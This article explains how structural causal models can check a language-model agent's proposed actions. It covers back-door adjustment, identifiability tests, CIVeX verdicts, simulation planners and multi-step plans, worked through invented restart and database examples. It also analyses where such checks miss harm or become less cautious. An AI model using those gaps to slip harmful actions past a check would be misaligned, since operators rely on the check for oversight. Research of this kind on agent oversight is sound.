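# Structural causal models as a check on the action plans of language-model agents: what intervention checks catch and miss

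## Background: causal models, interventions and agents that act

A structural causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system affect one another. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a random noise term. When someone sets one variable from outside, the equations for the other variables still hold, so the model can be used to predict what an action would do before anyone takes it. Statisticians and computer scientists developed these models to estimate the effects of interventions such as medical treatments and public policies. In 2026 a handful of preprints applied them to deciding whether to let a software agent built on a language model carry out an action it has proposed.

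### Agents that act

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. Some of its output is tool calls, which are short structured commands that other software executes, such as one to restart a server or overwrite a file. The model receives the result as text and produces its next call. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) lists deleting data, executing trades, deploying code and modifying databases among the jobs that such agents now do. Unlike a chatbot's mistaken sentence, a mistaken tool call changes the system immediately, without a person having to act on it.

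Most agents run behind some kind of guard, typically software that tests whether a call has the right format and whether the rules permit it. Those tests cover only the call itself, so a call can pass them all and still do damage. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes and runs a database migration, a scripted change to a database's structure. The script is valid and matches what the user asked for, but it also silently removes a foreign-key constraint, a rule that prevents one table from referring to records that do not exist in another. Other services rely on that rule, and the harm appears a step or two later, in a part of the system the agent was not checking.

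Rovai addresses a different failure, in which the action has no hidden side effect but the benefit the agent expects from it is not real. In past records, things tended to go well when people took the action, but this was because they mostly took it in cases that would have turned out well anyway. Neither the format of the call nor the permissions reveal this. A small example shows how large the error can be.

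### A restart that appears to help

In an invented example, half of an online service's faults are transient, such as a brief overload, and half are persistent, such as a corrupted configuration file. The engineers on duty can usually tell which kind they are facing, and they restart the service in 80% of transient faults and 20% of persistent ones. After a transient fault, the service recovers 90% of the time without a restart and 80% of the time with one. After a persistent fault, it recovers 30% of the time without a restart and 20% of the time with one. A restart therefore lowers the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for both kinds of fault, perhaps because it interrupts repairs already under way.

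Over 1,000 faults, these rates produce the following counts on average.

| Kind of fault | Restarts | Recoveries after a restart | No restart | Recoveries without a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient (500) | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Persistent (500) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 340 (68%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

An agent whose logs contain only restarts and recoveries has only the bottom row. In that row, the service recovers after 68% of restarts and in 42% of the cases without one, so restarting appears very effective. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because four out of five restarts took place during transient faults, which mostly clear up by themselves.

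The kind of fault is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes the two correlate even where the action has no effect. Here the confounding is strong enough to make a harmful action look helpful. Collecting more logs would not fix this, because a million faults would give the same 68% and 42% with smaller error bars.

Restarts are also a realistic test case. Rovai's benchmark includes a family of tasks in which restarting a service helps in about half of the instances and does harm in the rest, so that an agent cannot predict the effect from the action's name.

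### Structural causal models and causal graphs

To write the example as a structural causal model, let U stand for the kind of fault, T for the restart (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and Y for recovery (1 or 0). Each variable has its own noise term, N_U, N_T or N_Y: a random number between 0 and 1, drawn independently of the others. Three equations then generate the logs:

- U is "transient" if N_U is below 0.5, and "persistent" otherwise.
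- T is 1 if N_T is below 0.8 in a transient fault, or below 0.2 in a persistent one, and 0 otherwise.
- Y is 1 if N_Y is below 0.9 − 0.1T in a transient fault, or below 0.3 − 0.1T in a persistent one, and 0 otherwise.

The noise terms cover whatever the model leaves out. N_T, for instance, includes all the other reasons an engineer might restart the service on a given night.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a general definition with the same ingredients. A structural causal model consists of: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables that the model explains; one function for each explained variable; and a probability distribution over the background variables. They treat each function as a mechanism that does not change unless someone intervenes on it. They also assume that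 no variable causes itself through a loop. Two variables may share a background variable, which is then an unmeasured common cause of both.

A causal graph keeps only the arrows of such a model, each of which runs from one variable to another that it directly causes. The restart graph has arrows from U to T, from U to Y and from T to Y, but none of the percentages. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that there is essentially no hope of recovering the complete equations in many practical settings, so most methods of causal inference start from partial knowledge, such as a graph, and take the numbers from data.

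*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) points out that a graph's missing arrows represent its strongest assumptions. The restart graph has no arrow from T to U, which means that restarting the service is assumed not to turn one kind of fault into the other. It also has no fourth variable, which means that only the kind of fault is assumed to influence both the engineers' decision and the recovery. The graph is wrong if engineers also restart more readily at night, when low traffic makes recovery easier.

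### Observing a restart and causing one

An intervention, written do(T=t), sets the variable T to the value t from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, defines the operation as replacing the equation for T with T = t and leaving every other equation unchanged. P(Y | do(T=t)) is then the distribution of Y in the altered model. On the graph, the intervention removes every arrow into T and keeps the arrows out of it. In the restart example, the arrow from U to T disappears, while the arrows from U to Y and from T to Y remain.

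P(Y | T=t), by contrast, is the distribution of Y among the cases in which T happened to equal t, and computing it leaves the model unchanged. For restarts, these cases are the 500 faults in the table during which the engineers chose to restart, and 400 of them were transient. Under do(T=1) every fault gets a restart, and only half of the faults are transient.

*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) illustrates the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it with ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Low sales are a sign of low crime because they indicate a cool day, but shutting every ice cream shop would not change the crime rate.

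An agent that acts on logs is in a similar position, because the logs reflect the engineers' choices and not the agent's own rule. If the agent restarts the service at every fault, it removes the link between transient faults and restarts that produced the 68%.

According to Madapathi, the two quantities are equal when the agent takes into account its own action and the full state of the system, and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome. They are also equal when people assign the action at random. If the engineers had decided on restarts by tossing a coin, no arrow would point into T, and the raw comparison in the logs would be correct.

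Pearl, Glymour and Jewell note a further assumption, that the act of setting a variable from outside has no side effects of its own. A drug that doctors force on a patient against religious objections, for example, may work differently from the same drug taken willingly. The same problem could easily arise with agents. Suppose the engineers always divert traffic away from a server before they restart it, and the agent does not. The log would record T=1 in both cases, although the two operations differ and may have different effects.

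### The back-door formula and identifiable effects

Randomising restarts on a live service is expensive, and for some actions, such as deleting data, it is out of the question. If the logs also record the kind of fault, however, an analyst can compute the effect without any experiment:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_u P(y | t, u) P(u)

This is the back-door formula, and applying it is called back-door adjustment. For each value u of the confounder, the analyst finds the recovery rate among cases where the action was taken, then averages those rates, weighting each by how common that value of u is overall.

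Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give a short derivation. P_m denotes probabilities in the altered model, where no arrow leads into T. By definition, P(y | do(t)) equals P_m(y | t), which by the ordinary rules of probability is the sum over u of P_m(y | t, u) P_m(u | t). With the arrow from U to T gone and no other path linking them, T and U are independent, so P_m(u | t) equals P_m(u). The intervention doesn't change the equations for U and Y, so P_m(u) equals P(u) and P_m(y | t, u) equals P(y | t, u). P(y | do(t)) is therefore the sum over u of P(y | t, u) P(u), and an analyst can get every term in that sum from ordinary logs.

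It helps to put the corresponding expression for the raw comparison next to it:

P(y | t) = Σ_u P(y | t, u) P(u | t)

The raw comparison and the back-door formula average the same recovery rates but weight them differently. In the raw logs, the rate for transient faults has a weight of 0.8 among the restarts and 0.2 among the cases without one, so the comparison is between mostly easy faults and mostly hard ones. The back-door formula gives that rate a weight of 0.5 for restarts and non-restarts alike. A restart lowers the recovery rate by 10 points in each group, so with the same weights on both sides it also lowers the overall rate by 10 points.

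Confounding can also hide a benefit. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a drug trial with 700 patients, 357 men and 343 women. With the drug, 93% of the men and 73% of the women recover, compared with 87% and 69% without it. Adjusting for sex gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does. The pooled figures, which ignore sex, suggest that the drug is harmful. An agent working from pooled figures would miss a useful action.

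A set of variables is suitable for adjustment under the back-door criterion if none of them is a direct or indirect effect of T and together they block every path between T and Y that contains an arrow into T. Such a path, called a "back door", can make T and Y correlated even if T does not cause Y. In the same chapter's second drug example, the researchers measure blood pressure at the end of the study, after the drug has changed it, so adjusting for it would give a wrong answer. The equivalent mistake for the restart would be to adjust for the error rate ten minutes after the service came back up.

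An effect is identifiable if someone can compute it from the available data, provided that the causal graph is right. Pearl's 2012 definition is stricter in form, requiring that any two models that satisfy the same assumptions and produce the same distribution of data also agree on the effect. Suppose that the logs of the invented service leave out the kind of fault. The model above, in which a restart lowers recovery by 10 points, still produces recovery rates of 68% with a restart and 42% without. A rival model, in which engineers restart at random and a restart raises recovery by 26 points, produces the same rates. The two models' logs are indistinguishable, even though the effect is −10 points in one and +26 in the other. Unless the analyst can rule out an unmeasured common cause, the effect of a restart is not identifiable from those logs.

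An algorithm can establish this from the graph alone. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·) into expressions that do not. Other researchers proved the rules complete for causal effects, so if no sequence of them removes the do(·), the effect is not identifiable under the assumptions in the graph. Pearl wrote in 2018 that the procedure should then end in failure. A clear failure is much more useful than an unsupported estimate to an agent about to change a live system.

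Identifiability still depends on the graph, and the data may be unable to show that the graph is wrong. Pearl illustrates this with a three-variable graph of the same shape as the restart graph. An arrow connects every pair of variables, so the graph excludes no pattern of correlations, and no set of logs could confirm or refute it. The accuracy of an estimate based on that graph therefore depends on the judgment of the person who drew it. Causal inference in general requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe in *Causal Inference*.

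### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels by the information needed to answer them. Association, the lowest, concerns what one observation reveals about another, such as how likely it is that a service recovered, given that engineers restarted it. Intervention concerns what happens if someone acts, such as how likely recovery is if the agent restarts the service now. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular past case, such as whether a service that recovered after a restart last Tuesday would have recovered without one. Information from a higher level can answer questions at a lower one, but not the reverse. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what doubling a price would do. Past sales data alone cannot answer this, because earlier price rises happened under different conditions. Counterfactual questions go beyond what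 even a randomised experiment can answer, since nobody can rerun last Tuesday without the restart. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined. Testing an agent's next action means answering a question about intervention, but ordinary logs are data about association. The methods described here usually bridge this gap with a causal graph.

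### Proposing and checking

An intervention check is any test that uses a causal model to work out what an action would do before the action is executed. The language model proposes an action, and the causal model checks it. The language model can read an incident report, search documentation and come up with candidate actions in a situation that nobody planned for. The causal model can do none of this, but it provides explicit assumptions that a person can inspect and dispute, and a verdict calculated from them. Rovai keeps the two roles strictly separate, so CIVeX lets actions through or holds them back but does not propose any.

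Existing systems carry out the check in two ways. An effect-estimation check, used by CIVeX, estimates the action's effect on a stated outcome from past data and a causal graph. It suits cases like the restart, where it is unclear whether the action helps. In a simulation check, used by Madapathi's planner, a model of the system is run forward from the proposed action and is used to check whether any predicted states are unsafe. This suits cases like the database migration, where the immediate result is fine and the damage comes later.

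Both systems come from single-author preprints from 2026, and each author tested mainly on self-built benchmarks or simulated environments. Neither study covers the whole division of labour, because Madapathi's experiments involve no language model and Rovai's benchmark supplies each proposed action instead of taking it from a working agent.

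## How a check runs, from proposed action to verdict

### From a tool call to a causal question

CIVeX starts from a structured description of the proposed action, which Rovai calls an action frame. The frame has six entries: the tool, the variable the action sets, the value it assigns, the outcome it should improve, its expected cost in the same units as the outcome, and whether it is reversible. For the faulty service, the frame might list the restart tool, the variable T, the value 1, and recovery as the outcome. If the team considers the interruption equivalent to losing 2 percentage points of recovery probability, the cost is 0.02. The team might also mark the restart as reversible. CIVeX takes the completed frame as given, so any mistake made in converting the agent's text into a frame carries over into the check.

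Some calls never reach the causal part of the check. CIVeX lets through a call that only reads data or performs a calculation, and it rejects a malformed call or one in a risk class that the operator has forbidden. For every other call, the frame determines a query:

E[Y | do(T=t)]

This is the average value of the outcome Y under the intervention. For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, the average is simply a probability. On its own it cannot settle whether to act, because a 50% chance of recovery is good if the alternative is 30% and bad if the alternative is 60%. CIVeX therefore estimates the difference between acting and not acting:

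θ = E[Y | do(T=1)] − E[Y | do(T=0)]

### Testing whether the effect is identifiable

The next step uses the committed graph, the causal graph that the verifier treats as true. CIVeX does not learn this graph from data. The graph may contain hidden-confounder edges, two-headed arrows that mark pairs of variables that may share an unmeasured cause. If such an edge joins the action and the outcome, no set of measured variables can block the path it represents, so back-door adjustment fails.

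Without such an edge, the test is often easy. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* restates Pearl's theorem that adjusting for all of an action's direct causes is enough if they have been measured. In the restart graph, the kind of fault is the only direct cause of a restart, so recording it in the logs is enough.

CIVeX can also use front-door adjustment, which sometimes works despite a hidden confounder. It requires a measured variable M that carries the whole effect of T on Y and that the hidden cause influences only through T. Suppose a restart helped recovery only by freeing memory, and the logs recorded memory use just afterwards. An analyst could then estimate how restarts change memory use and how memory use changes recovery, and combine the two:

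P(y | do(t)) = Σ_m P(m | t) Σ_t' P(y | t', m) P(t')

The inner sum adjusts the link from memory use to recovery for whether a restart took place, which blocks the path through the hidden cause. Real actions seldom meet the requirement that the intermediate variable carry their whole effect. Memory use alone would not carry the whole effect of a restart, because a restart also drops open connections and reloads the configuration.

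Rovai's rules allow other arguments for identifiability, but his implementation tries only these two. It can therefore treat an effect as unidentifiable when a complete algorithm would find a formula for it. This makes the check too cautious and leads to unnecessary experiments and refusals.

### The estimate, the bound and the four verdicts

If the effect is identifiable, CIVeX estimates it with an ordinary least squares regression of the outcome on the action and the adjustment variables. The coefficient on the action is the estimate of θ. CIVeX then computes a lower confidence bound, which the true effect falls below with a probability of at most 5%, the limit Rovai sets. In a large sample, the bound is the estimate minus about 1.64 standard errors. CIVeX's error guarantee depends on this bound, which is one-sided because only an overestimate can lead to the execution of a harmful action.

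The operator sets two thresholds, one for the bound and one for the cost. These thresholds and the result of the identifiability test determine the verdict.

| Is the effect identifiable? | Further condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The bound reaches the utility threshold and the cost is within the risk threshold | EXECUTE |
| Yes | The bound is below the utility threshold, or the cost is above the risk threshold | REJECT |
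| No | The action is reversible and its cost is within the risk threshold | EXPERIMENT |
| No | The action is irreversible, or its cost is above the risk threshold | ABSTAIN |

The check returns REJECT both when an action is harmful and when the data are too thin to show that it helps. If the estimated benefit is 5 points with a standard error of 4, the lower bound is about −1.6 points, and the check rejects the action just as it would reject one that clearly does damage. An agent that sees only the verdict can't tell whether to drop the action or collect more data.

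The rules also compare benefit and cost with separate thresholds rather than with each other. If the utility threshold is 0 and the risk threshold is 0.5, an action with a benefit bound of +0.1 and a cost of 0.3 gets the verdict EXECUTE, although the cost is three times the benefit that the data support. An operator can avoid this by setting the utility threshold at least as high as the cost.

### The restart, checked

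With the kind of fault in the logs, back-door adjustment gives the two kinds equal weight, and the averages are:

E[Y | do(T=1)] = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

E[Y | do(T=0)] = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

The service recovers in 50% of cases if the agent restarts it at every fault and in 60% if the agent never restarts it, so the effect of restarting is −10 points. With 1,000 logged faults, the standard error is about 2.9 points, which puts the lower confidence bound near −15 points. This is below the utility threshold of 0, so the verdict is REJECT. More logs would move the bound closer to −10 points, which is still below the threshold. The verdict does not depend on the raw comparison of 68% with 42%.

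Now suppose the logs don't record the kind of fault, and the graph marks this with a hidden-confounder edge between restart and recovery. Neither form of adjustment works. Because the frame lists the restart as reversible and needing few resources, the verdict is EXPERIMENT. Under CIVeX, the agent should then gather the missing evidence and resubmit the action with it. The agent might toss a coin at each of the next 1,000 faults to decide whether to restart. On average, 250 of the 500 restarts would end in recovery, compared with 300 of the 500 faults left alone. Random assignment removes the hidden-confounder edge, and on these data CIVeX returns REJECT.

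This is the right answer, but the experiment leaves unresolved about 50 faults that would have cleared without a restart. The frame put the damage from a restart at 2 points, but restarting did a further 10 points of damage. Nobody could have entered the correct figure beforehand, because the experiment was run to find it. The risk threshold therefore limits only foreseen damage, and an operator would be wise to cap the number of trials as well. This problem does not arise in Rovai's benchmark, because the program that generates each case also supplies a finished randomised dataset.

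### An action that passes, and its certificate

Rovai's worked example concerns adding an index, a structure that speeds up searches in a database table. The outcome is the time saved, in milliseconds. In the committed graph, query volume and write volume affect both whether someone adds an index and how much time is saved, and there are no hidden-confounder edges. A regression that includes both volumes gives an estimate of +3.10 and a lower confidence bound of +2.85. The bound exceeds the utility threshold of 0, and the cost of 0.05 is within the risk threshold of 0.5, so CIVeX returns EXECUTE.

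If the graph also had a hidden-confounder edge between the index and the time saved, the same data would produce no certificate, and the agent would have to experiment or abstain. The verdict therefore depends on whether a person chose to include that edge.

With each EXECUTE verdict, CIVeX issues a certificate that contains:

- the committed graph and a labelled list of assumptions;
- the argument for identifiability, such as back-door adjustment on query volume and write volume;
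- the estimate and its lower confidence bound;
- a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, which changes if anyone alters a record;
- an upper bound on the potential harm, given the assumptions.

An auditor can later use the certificate to repeat the calculation and dispute a particular arrow or assumption. The last entry is weaker than its description suggests. In the index example it is 0.05, the same as the cost in the action frame. The certificate also covers only the stated outcome, so the calculation would not show if the index slowed down another service that writes to the table.

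### Several candidate graphs

People who know a system well may still disagree about its causal graph, so Rovai's rules accept a set of candidate graphs. If the effect is identifiable under all of them, CIVeX computes a bound for each and uses the lowest. Suppose a second expert proposed a different graph for the index, and the adjustment based on that graph gave a bound of −0.2. The verdict would change from EXECUTE to REJECT, however strong the evidence was under the first graph.

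If the effect is unidentifiable under even one candidate graph, CIVeX treats it as unidentifiable. Adding a candidate graph can therefore make the verdict less cautious. For example, the restart gets REJECT under the graph with the recorded fault type. If someone adds a second graph with a hidden-confounder edge, the verdict becomes EXPERIMENT, and the agent may try an action found harmful under the first graph. Rovai used a single graph in every test, so there is no evidence yet on how the rule behaves in practice.

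### Average effects and the case at hand

The query E[Y | do(T=t)] averages over all the cases in the data, but an agent usually faces one case and knows something about it. This makes no difference in the restart example, because a restart is equally harmful in both kinds of fault. Suppose instead that a restart raised recovery by 20 points in transient faults and lowered it by 10 in persistent ones. The average effect would be +5 points, and with enough data CIVeX would return EXECUTE even when the agent already knew the fault was persistent. Restricting the query to cases like the present one, E[Y | do(T=t), U=u], fixes this but leaves less data for each estimate, which lowers the bound.

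### Checking by simulation

In the database migration example, the harm appears in a variable that nobody listed as the outcome. Madapathi's planner can still catch the harm because it predicts the whole state of the system and checks every part of that state that the safety condition covers.

The forward model, which makes the predictions, has one small neural network for each variable. Each network computes its variable's next value from the current values of that variable's direct causes. An action sets one or more variables to given values, and the model skips the networks for those variables, as the definition of an intervention requires. The change affects other variables only along the arrows of the graph, starting at the next step.

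The planner takes the current state, a list of candidate actions, a safety condition, a goal and a horizon of H steps. It then works as follows:

1. For each candidate, it predicts the state after the action, and then the states up to step H with no further action.
2. It discards the candidate if any predicted state breaks the safety condition.
3. If no candidate remains, it defers, which means that it takes no action and leaves the decision to someone else.
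4. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the highest predicted goal value, with a bonus for candidates that reach the goal at some step.

For example, in an invented version of the migration, the safety condition is that fewer than 1% of requests fail, and H is 3.

| Candidate | Failed requests, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Goal value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate, dropping the constraint | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.9 | Discarded |
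| Migrate with the table locked | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8 | Discarded |
| Migrate in small batches | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.7 | Chosen |
| Migrate half of the table | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4 | Safe, but worth less |

With a horizon of two steps, the planner would have chosen the first candidate. A longer horizon catches later harm, but each prediction starts from the last predicted state, so errors can build up.

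The planner also ignores the uncertainty in its predictions. A candidate with a predicted failure rate of 0.9% counts as safe under a limit of 1%, even if the model is often wrong by half a percentage point. CIVeX would lower its bound to account for similar uncertainty.

The safety condition applies to the predicted state, not to the difference an action makes. If 5% of requests are already failing during an outage and no action can bring the rate below 1% within one step, the planner will discard every candidate, including the one that would end the outage soonest, and defer. An effect-estimation check handles this case better because it compares acting with not acting. An operator who wants to use the planner for repairs would need a different condition, such as requiring that the failure rate not rise above the level predicted without any action.

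Madapathi also describes a do-wrapper, which lets the planner use forward models that have no causal graph. The model predicts the next state as if the agent had not acted, the wrapper overwrites the variables that the action sets, and the model continues from the resulting state. This requires only a list of the variables that each action sets. The wrapper is exactly right in his environments because actions there affect other variables only through the later dynamics.

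### Comparing the outcome with the prediction

CIVeX and Madapathi's planner both finish before the action runs. Causal Compose, the system described in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), continues afterwards. It treats the agent's surroundings as a set of modules, such as the payment and shipping services of a shop, and uses records of past actions and responses to build a graph of which modules affect which. It can run in a prediction-only mode, which does not change the agent's choices, or in a control mode, which repeats a loop until the task ends.

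In control mode, the language model proposes an action, and Causal Compose checks its prerequisites by looking up the modules with arrows into the one the action would change. For example, if an agent proposes to ship an order and payment is a direct cause of shipping, the payment has to be in place. Causal Compose then predicts the effects on the module the action would change and on those further downstream. If a prerequisite is missing or the predicted effects conflict, the action goes back for revision, and otherwise it runs.

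For linear systems, Song and Cai calculate the total effect of module k on module j by multiplying the arrow strengths along each directed path from k to j, then adding the results. If each unit of payment raises shipping by 0.5 units and each unit of shipping lowers stock by 0.4, that path contributes −0.2. If each unit of payment also directly raises stock by 0.1 by releasing reserved items, the total effect is −0.1. A check that followed only one of these paths would get the size or even the direction of the effect wrong.

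After the action, Causal Compose subtracts the predicted state from the observed one. It uses the difference, called the residual, in the next decision and adds it to the evidence for the graph. This can show that the model is out of date, but only after at least one action has been based on its prediction.

A small residual is weak evidence that the causal model is right, because a residual compares the outcome with the forecast, not with what would have happened without the action. Suppose a confounded model predicts recovery after 68% of restarts, and the agent restarts the service in the same pattern as the engineers did, mostly during transient faults. The service will recover after about 68% of the agent's restarts, and the residuals will average zero even though every restart lowers the chance of recovery. The error shows only if the agent departs from the old pattern. If it restarts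 at every fault, the service recovers in 50% of cases, 18 points below the prediction.

The loop also leaves the revision to the language model. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that even reliable predictions may not influence an agent's decisions as intended. If the surrounding software enforces CIVeX's verdict, the verdict's effect does not depend on how the model responds.

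### Plans of several actions

Agents rarely stop after one action, and earlier actions change the conditions for later ones. CIVeX has no rule for this. Rovai assumes that an action in one case does not affect the outcome in another, but two steps of a plan that act on the same service violate that assumption. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) deals with a similar problem in permissions, where a sequence of tool calls breaks a policy even though each call is allowed.

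Pearl and Robins (2013), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans from Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, give a formula for the effect of a whole plan. For two actions a1 and a2, with l standing for what someone observes between them, it is:

P(y | do(a1), do(a2)) = Σ_l P(y | a1, l, a2) P(l | a1)

For each possible observation l, the formula weights the probability of the outcome after both actions by how often l occurs after the first action. The back-door formula would use the overall frequency of l instead, which is a mistake with plans because the first action may change l.

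In an invented example, a service has a main server and a standby that takes over when the main one is down. The agent plans to upgrade the standby (a1) and then restart the main server (a2). Between the two steps, the standby is either ready or not (l). It is ready 95% of the time without an upgrade, but only 10% of the time just after one, because it is still loading data. The next table gives the probability that the service is healthy an hour later.

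| Actions | Standby ready | Standby not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 90% |
| Upgrade only | 93% | 93% |
| Restart only | 96% | 40% |
| Upgrade, then restart | 99% | 43% |

The upgrade alone raises the probability from 90% to 93%. The restart alone gives 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 40%, or 93.2%. With enough data, both actions pass an effect-estimation check, and someone who simply added their effects would expect about 96% from the plan. The formula gives a very different result:

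0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 43% = 48.6%

The plan nearly halves the chance of a healthy service. The restart is normally safe only because the standby can take over, and the upgrade removes that protection.

Ordinary adjustment methods would miss this. If 10% of the logged cases include an upgrade, the standby is ready in 86.5% of all cases. Weighting by that overall frequency makes the plan appear to give 91.4%, slightly better than doing nothing. A regression that includes the standby's status would also miss the harm, because the upgrade adds 3 points within each column of the table and does all its harm by moving cases from the left column to the right. According to the documentation of *gfoRmula*, a statistical package for estimating the effects of treatments over time, conventional regression cannot adjust properly when earlier treatment affects later confounders.

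### When the formula for plans holds

The two-step formula requires that nothing confounds the first action and the outcome once the second action is fixed from outside. It also requires that the first action and the observation l together block every back-door path from the second action to the outcome. In the example, both conditions hold if engineers upgrade on a fixed schedule and decide whether to restart based only on whether an upgrade has taken place and whether the standby is ready. The formula gives a wrong answer if they also consult a warning light that predicts failures but isn't recorded in the logs.

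The formula can hold even when some variables are hidden. Pearl and Robins use the example of AIDS patients who receive a drug at two times. The first doctor bases the dose on the patient's unrecorded medical history. The second doctor knows the first dose and whether the patient has since had a certain kind of pneumonia. Unmeasured immune status affects both the pneumonia and survival. The formula holds here with the pneumonia as l. The history affects survival only through the pneumonia's influence on the second dose, and fixing that dose from outside blocks this path. Immune status affects the second dose only through the pneumonia, which is recorded. If the pneumonia were also unrecorded, the conditions would fail.

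For a plan of n actions, l_k is what someone observes before action k, and the formula becomes:

P(y | do(a1), …, do(an)) = Σ P(y | l1, …, ln, a1, …, an) × Π_k P(l_k | l1, …, l_(k−1), a1, …, a_(k−1))

Pearl and Robins provide a procedure for testing a plan against a graph. For each action in order, the procedure looks for a smallest set of measured variables that the action does not affect and that blocks its remaining back-door paths. If no such set exists for some action, the plan fails the test. Pearl and Robins proved that choosing a smallest set at one step never makes a later step fail when it could have succeeded, so the procedure needs no backtracking. Some plans that fail still have identifiable effects, so a check that relied on this test would sometimes reject a plan unnecessarily.

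The data may be a bigger obstacle than the graph. *PROTECT-Preterm*, a protocol for a study of probiotics in very preterm infants, lists five assumptions for estimates of this kind: the data include all relevant confounders, they contain enough examples of each strategy, the interventions are well defined, the regression models are correct, and one infant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Agents are likely to have trouble with the second assumption, that there are enough examples of each strategy. Careful engineers do not restart the main server while the standby is loading, so the logs may contain no cases for the bottom right cell of the table, which has a weight of 90% in the calculation.

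Simulation partly solves this problem. As Madapathi points out, a model with a separate mechanism for each variable can combine mechanisms learned from different data. For example, it could use data from times when the standby had failed by itself to learn what happens when the main server restarts without one, then apply this to the period after an upgrade. The prediction depends on the assumption that the two situations work alike.

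Checking again before each step also helps if the check uses the current state. After the upgrade, a simulation that starts with the standby still loading would predict the outage, and the check would reject the restart. An effect-estimation check would need to restrict its query to cases in the same state. But if the first step is irreversible, the agent may find out too late that no safe second step exists. Step-by-step checks can also block sound plans, because a step that is harmful by itself, such as taking a service offline, may be the right way to begin a repair.

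In practice an agent can often do better with a conditional plan, in which a later action depends on what it observes. *Probabilistic Evaluation of Sequential Plans* covers only fixed plans in detail, and *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) shows how to compute the effects of conditional ones with existing algorithms for causal effects. In the example, the agent could upgrade the standby and restart the main server only if the standby is ready. The weights stay the same, but the bottom right cell gives way to the 93% for an upgrade without a restart:

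0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 93% = 93.6%

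## What can be proved about intervention checks

### What logs alone can settle

Two models of the restart example fit the same logs, though restarting lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in one and raises it by 26 in the other. A third model, in which restarting has no effect, also fits. In it, a single hidden variable determines both whether the engineers restart the service and whether it recovers. The model produces a restart and a recovery in 34% of faults, a restart without a recovery in 16%, a recovery without a restart in 21%, and neither in 29%, which are the frequencies in the logs.

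Bareinboim and colleagues use the same kind of construction to prove part of their causal hierarchy theorem. For every structural causal model, there is another that produces the same observational data but gives a different answer about some intervention. The result for counterfactuals, one level up the hierarchy, is slightly weaker. Experiments almost never determine the answer to every counterfactual question. Here "almost never" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

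More data or computing power does not remove this limit. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems in which a description of constant length is enough to answer observational questions, but answering interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the system's size. The paper gives this as one reason why a model trained only to predict observations may not become good at predicting interventions. This is a worst-case result, and language models are also trained on reports of experiments, which contain more than observational data.

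As Bareinboim and colleagues stress, the theorem still allows causal inference from logs combined with assumptions. But designers who claim their check needs neither a graph nor an experiment are relying on some other assumption, even if they don't state it.

### What a graph adds

Once someone supplies a causal graph, an algorithm can determine which effects can be computed from the logs. Shpitser and Pearl (2006) gave such an algorithm in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. It takes a graph and a causal query and returns either a formula for the effect or a failure. They proved that if it fails, no other method can compute the effect from that graph and those data.

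Shpitser and Pearl (2008) explain the algorithm's steps in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*. The algorithm first discards every variable except the outcome and its direct and indirect causes. It then splits the remaining variables into groups connected by hidden-confounder edges and solves each group separately. It fails if it reaches a group that it cannot split and in which hidden confounders still connect the action to the variables downstream of it. When it fails, it returns the part of the graph responsible, which Shpitser and Pearl call a hedge. The hedge shows an operator where an extra measurement might help.

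The smallest hedge has only an arrow from T to Y and a hidden-confounder edge between them. The restart graph has this form when the logs omit the kind of fault. Shpitser and Pearl prove that a hedge rules out every formula by constructing two models with identical data and different effects. In one possible version for an online service, half of all incidents involve a memory leak, the logs do not record leaks, and the engineers restart the service exactly when there is one. In the first model, the service crashes if there is a leak and no restart, or a restart and no leak. In the second model, it never crashes. The engineers' policy produces no crashes in either model, so the logs are the same. An agent that restarted the service at every incident would crash it half the time in the first model and never in the second.

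The proof allows the equations to take any form. An analyst who assumes more, for instance that all the equations are linear, can sometimes compute an effect for which the algorithm finds no formula. Therefore, when the algorithm fails, the graph and the data alone are not enough to determine the effect.

*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) shows that the completeness result also covers effects within a subgroup, such as the effect of a restart when memory use is high. Narrowing the query to a subgroup can make an unidentifiable effect identifiable, or an identifiable one unidentifiable. An agent should therefore rerun the identifiability test when it adds what it knows about the current case to its query.

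Shpitser and Pearl also show two graphs in which an effect is identifiable even though back-door and front-door adjustment both fail. CIVeX tries only those two methods. If it used the full algorithm, a finding that an effect is unidentifiable would be a proven fact about the committed graph.
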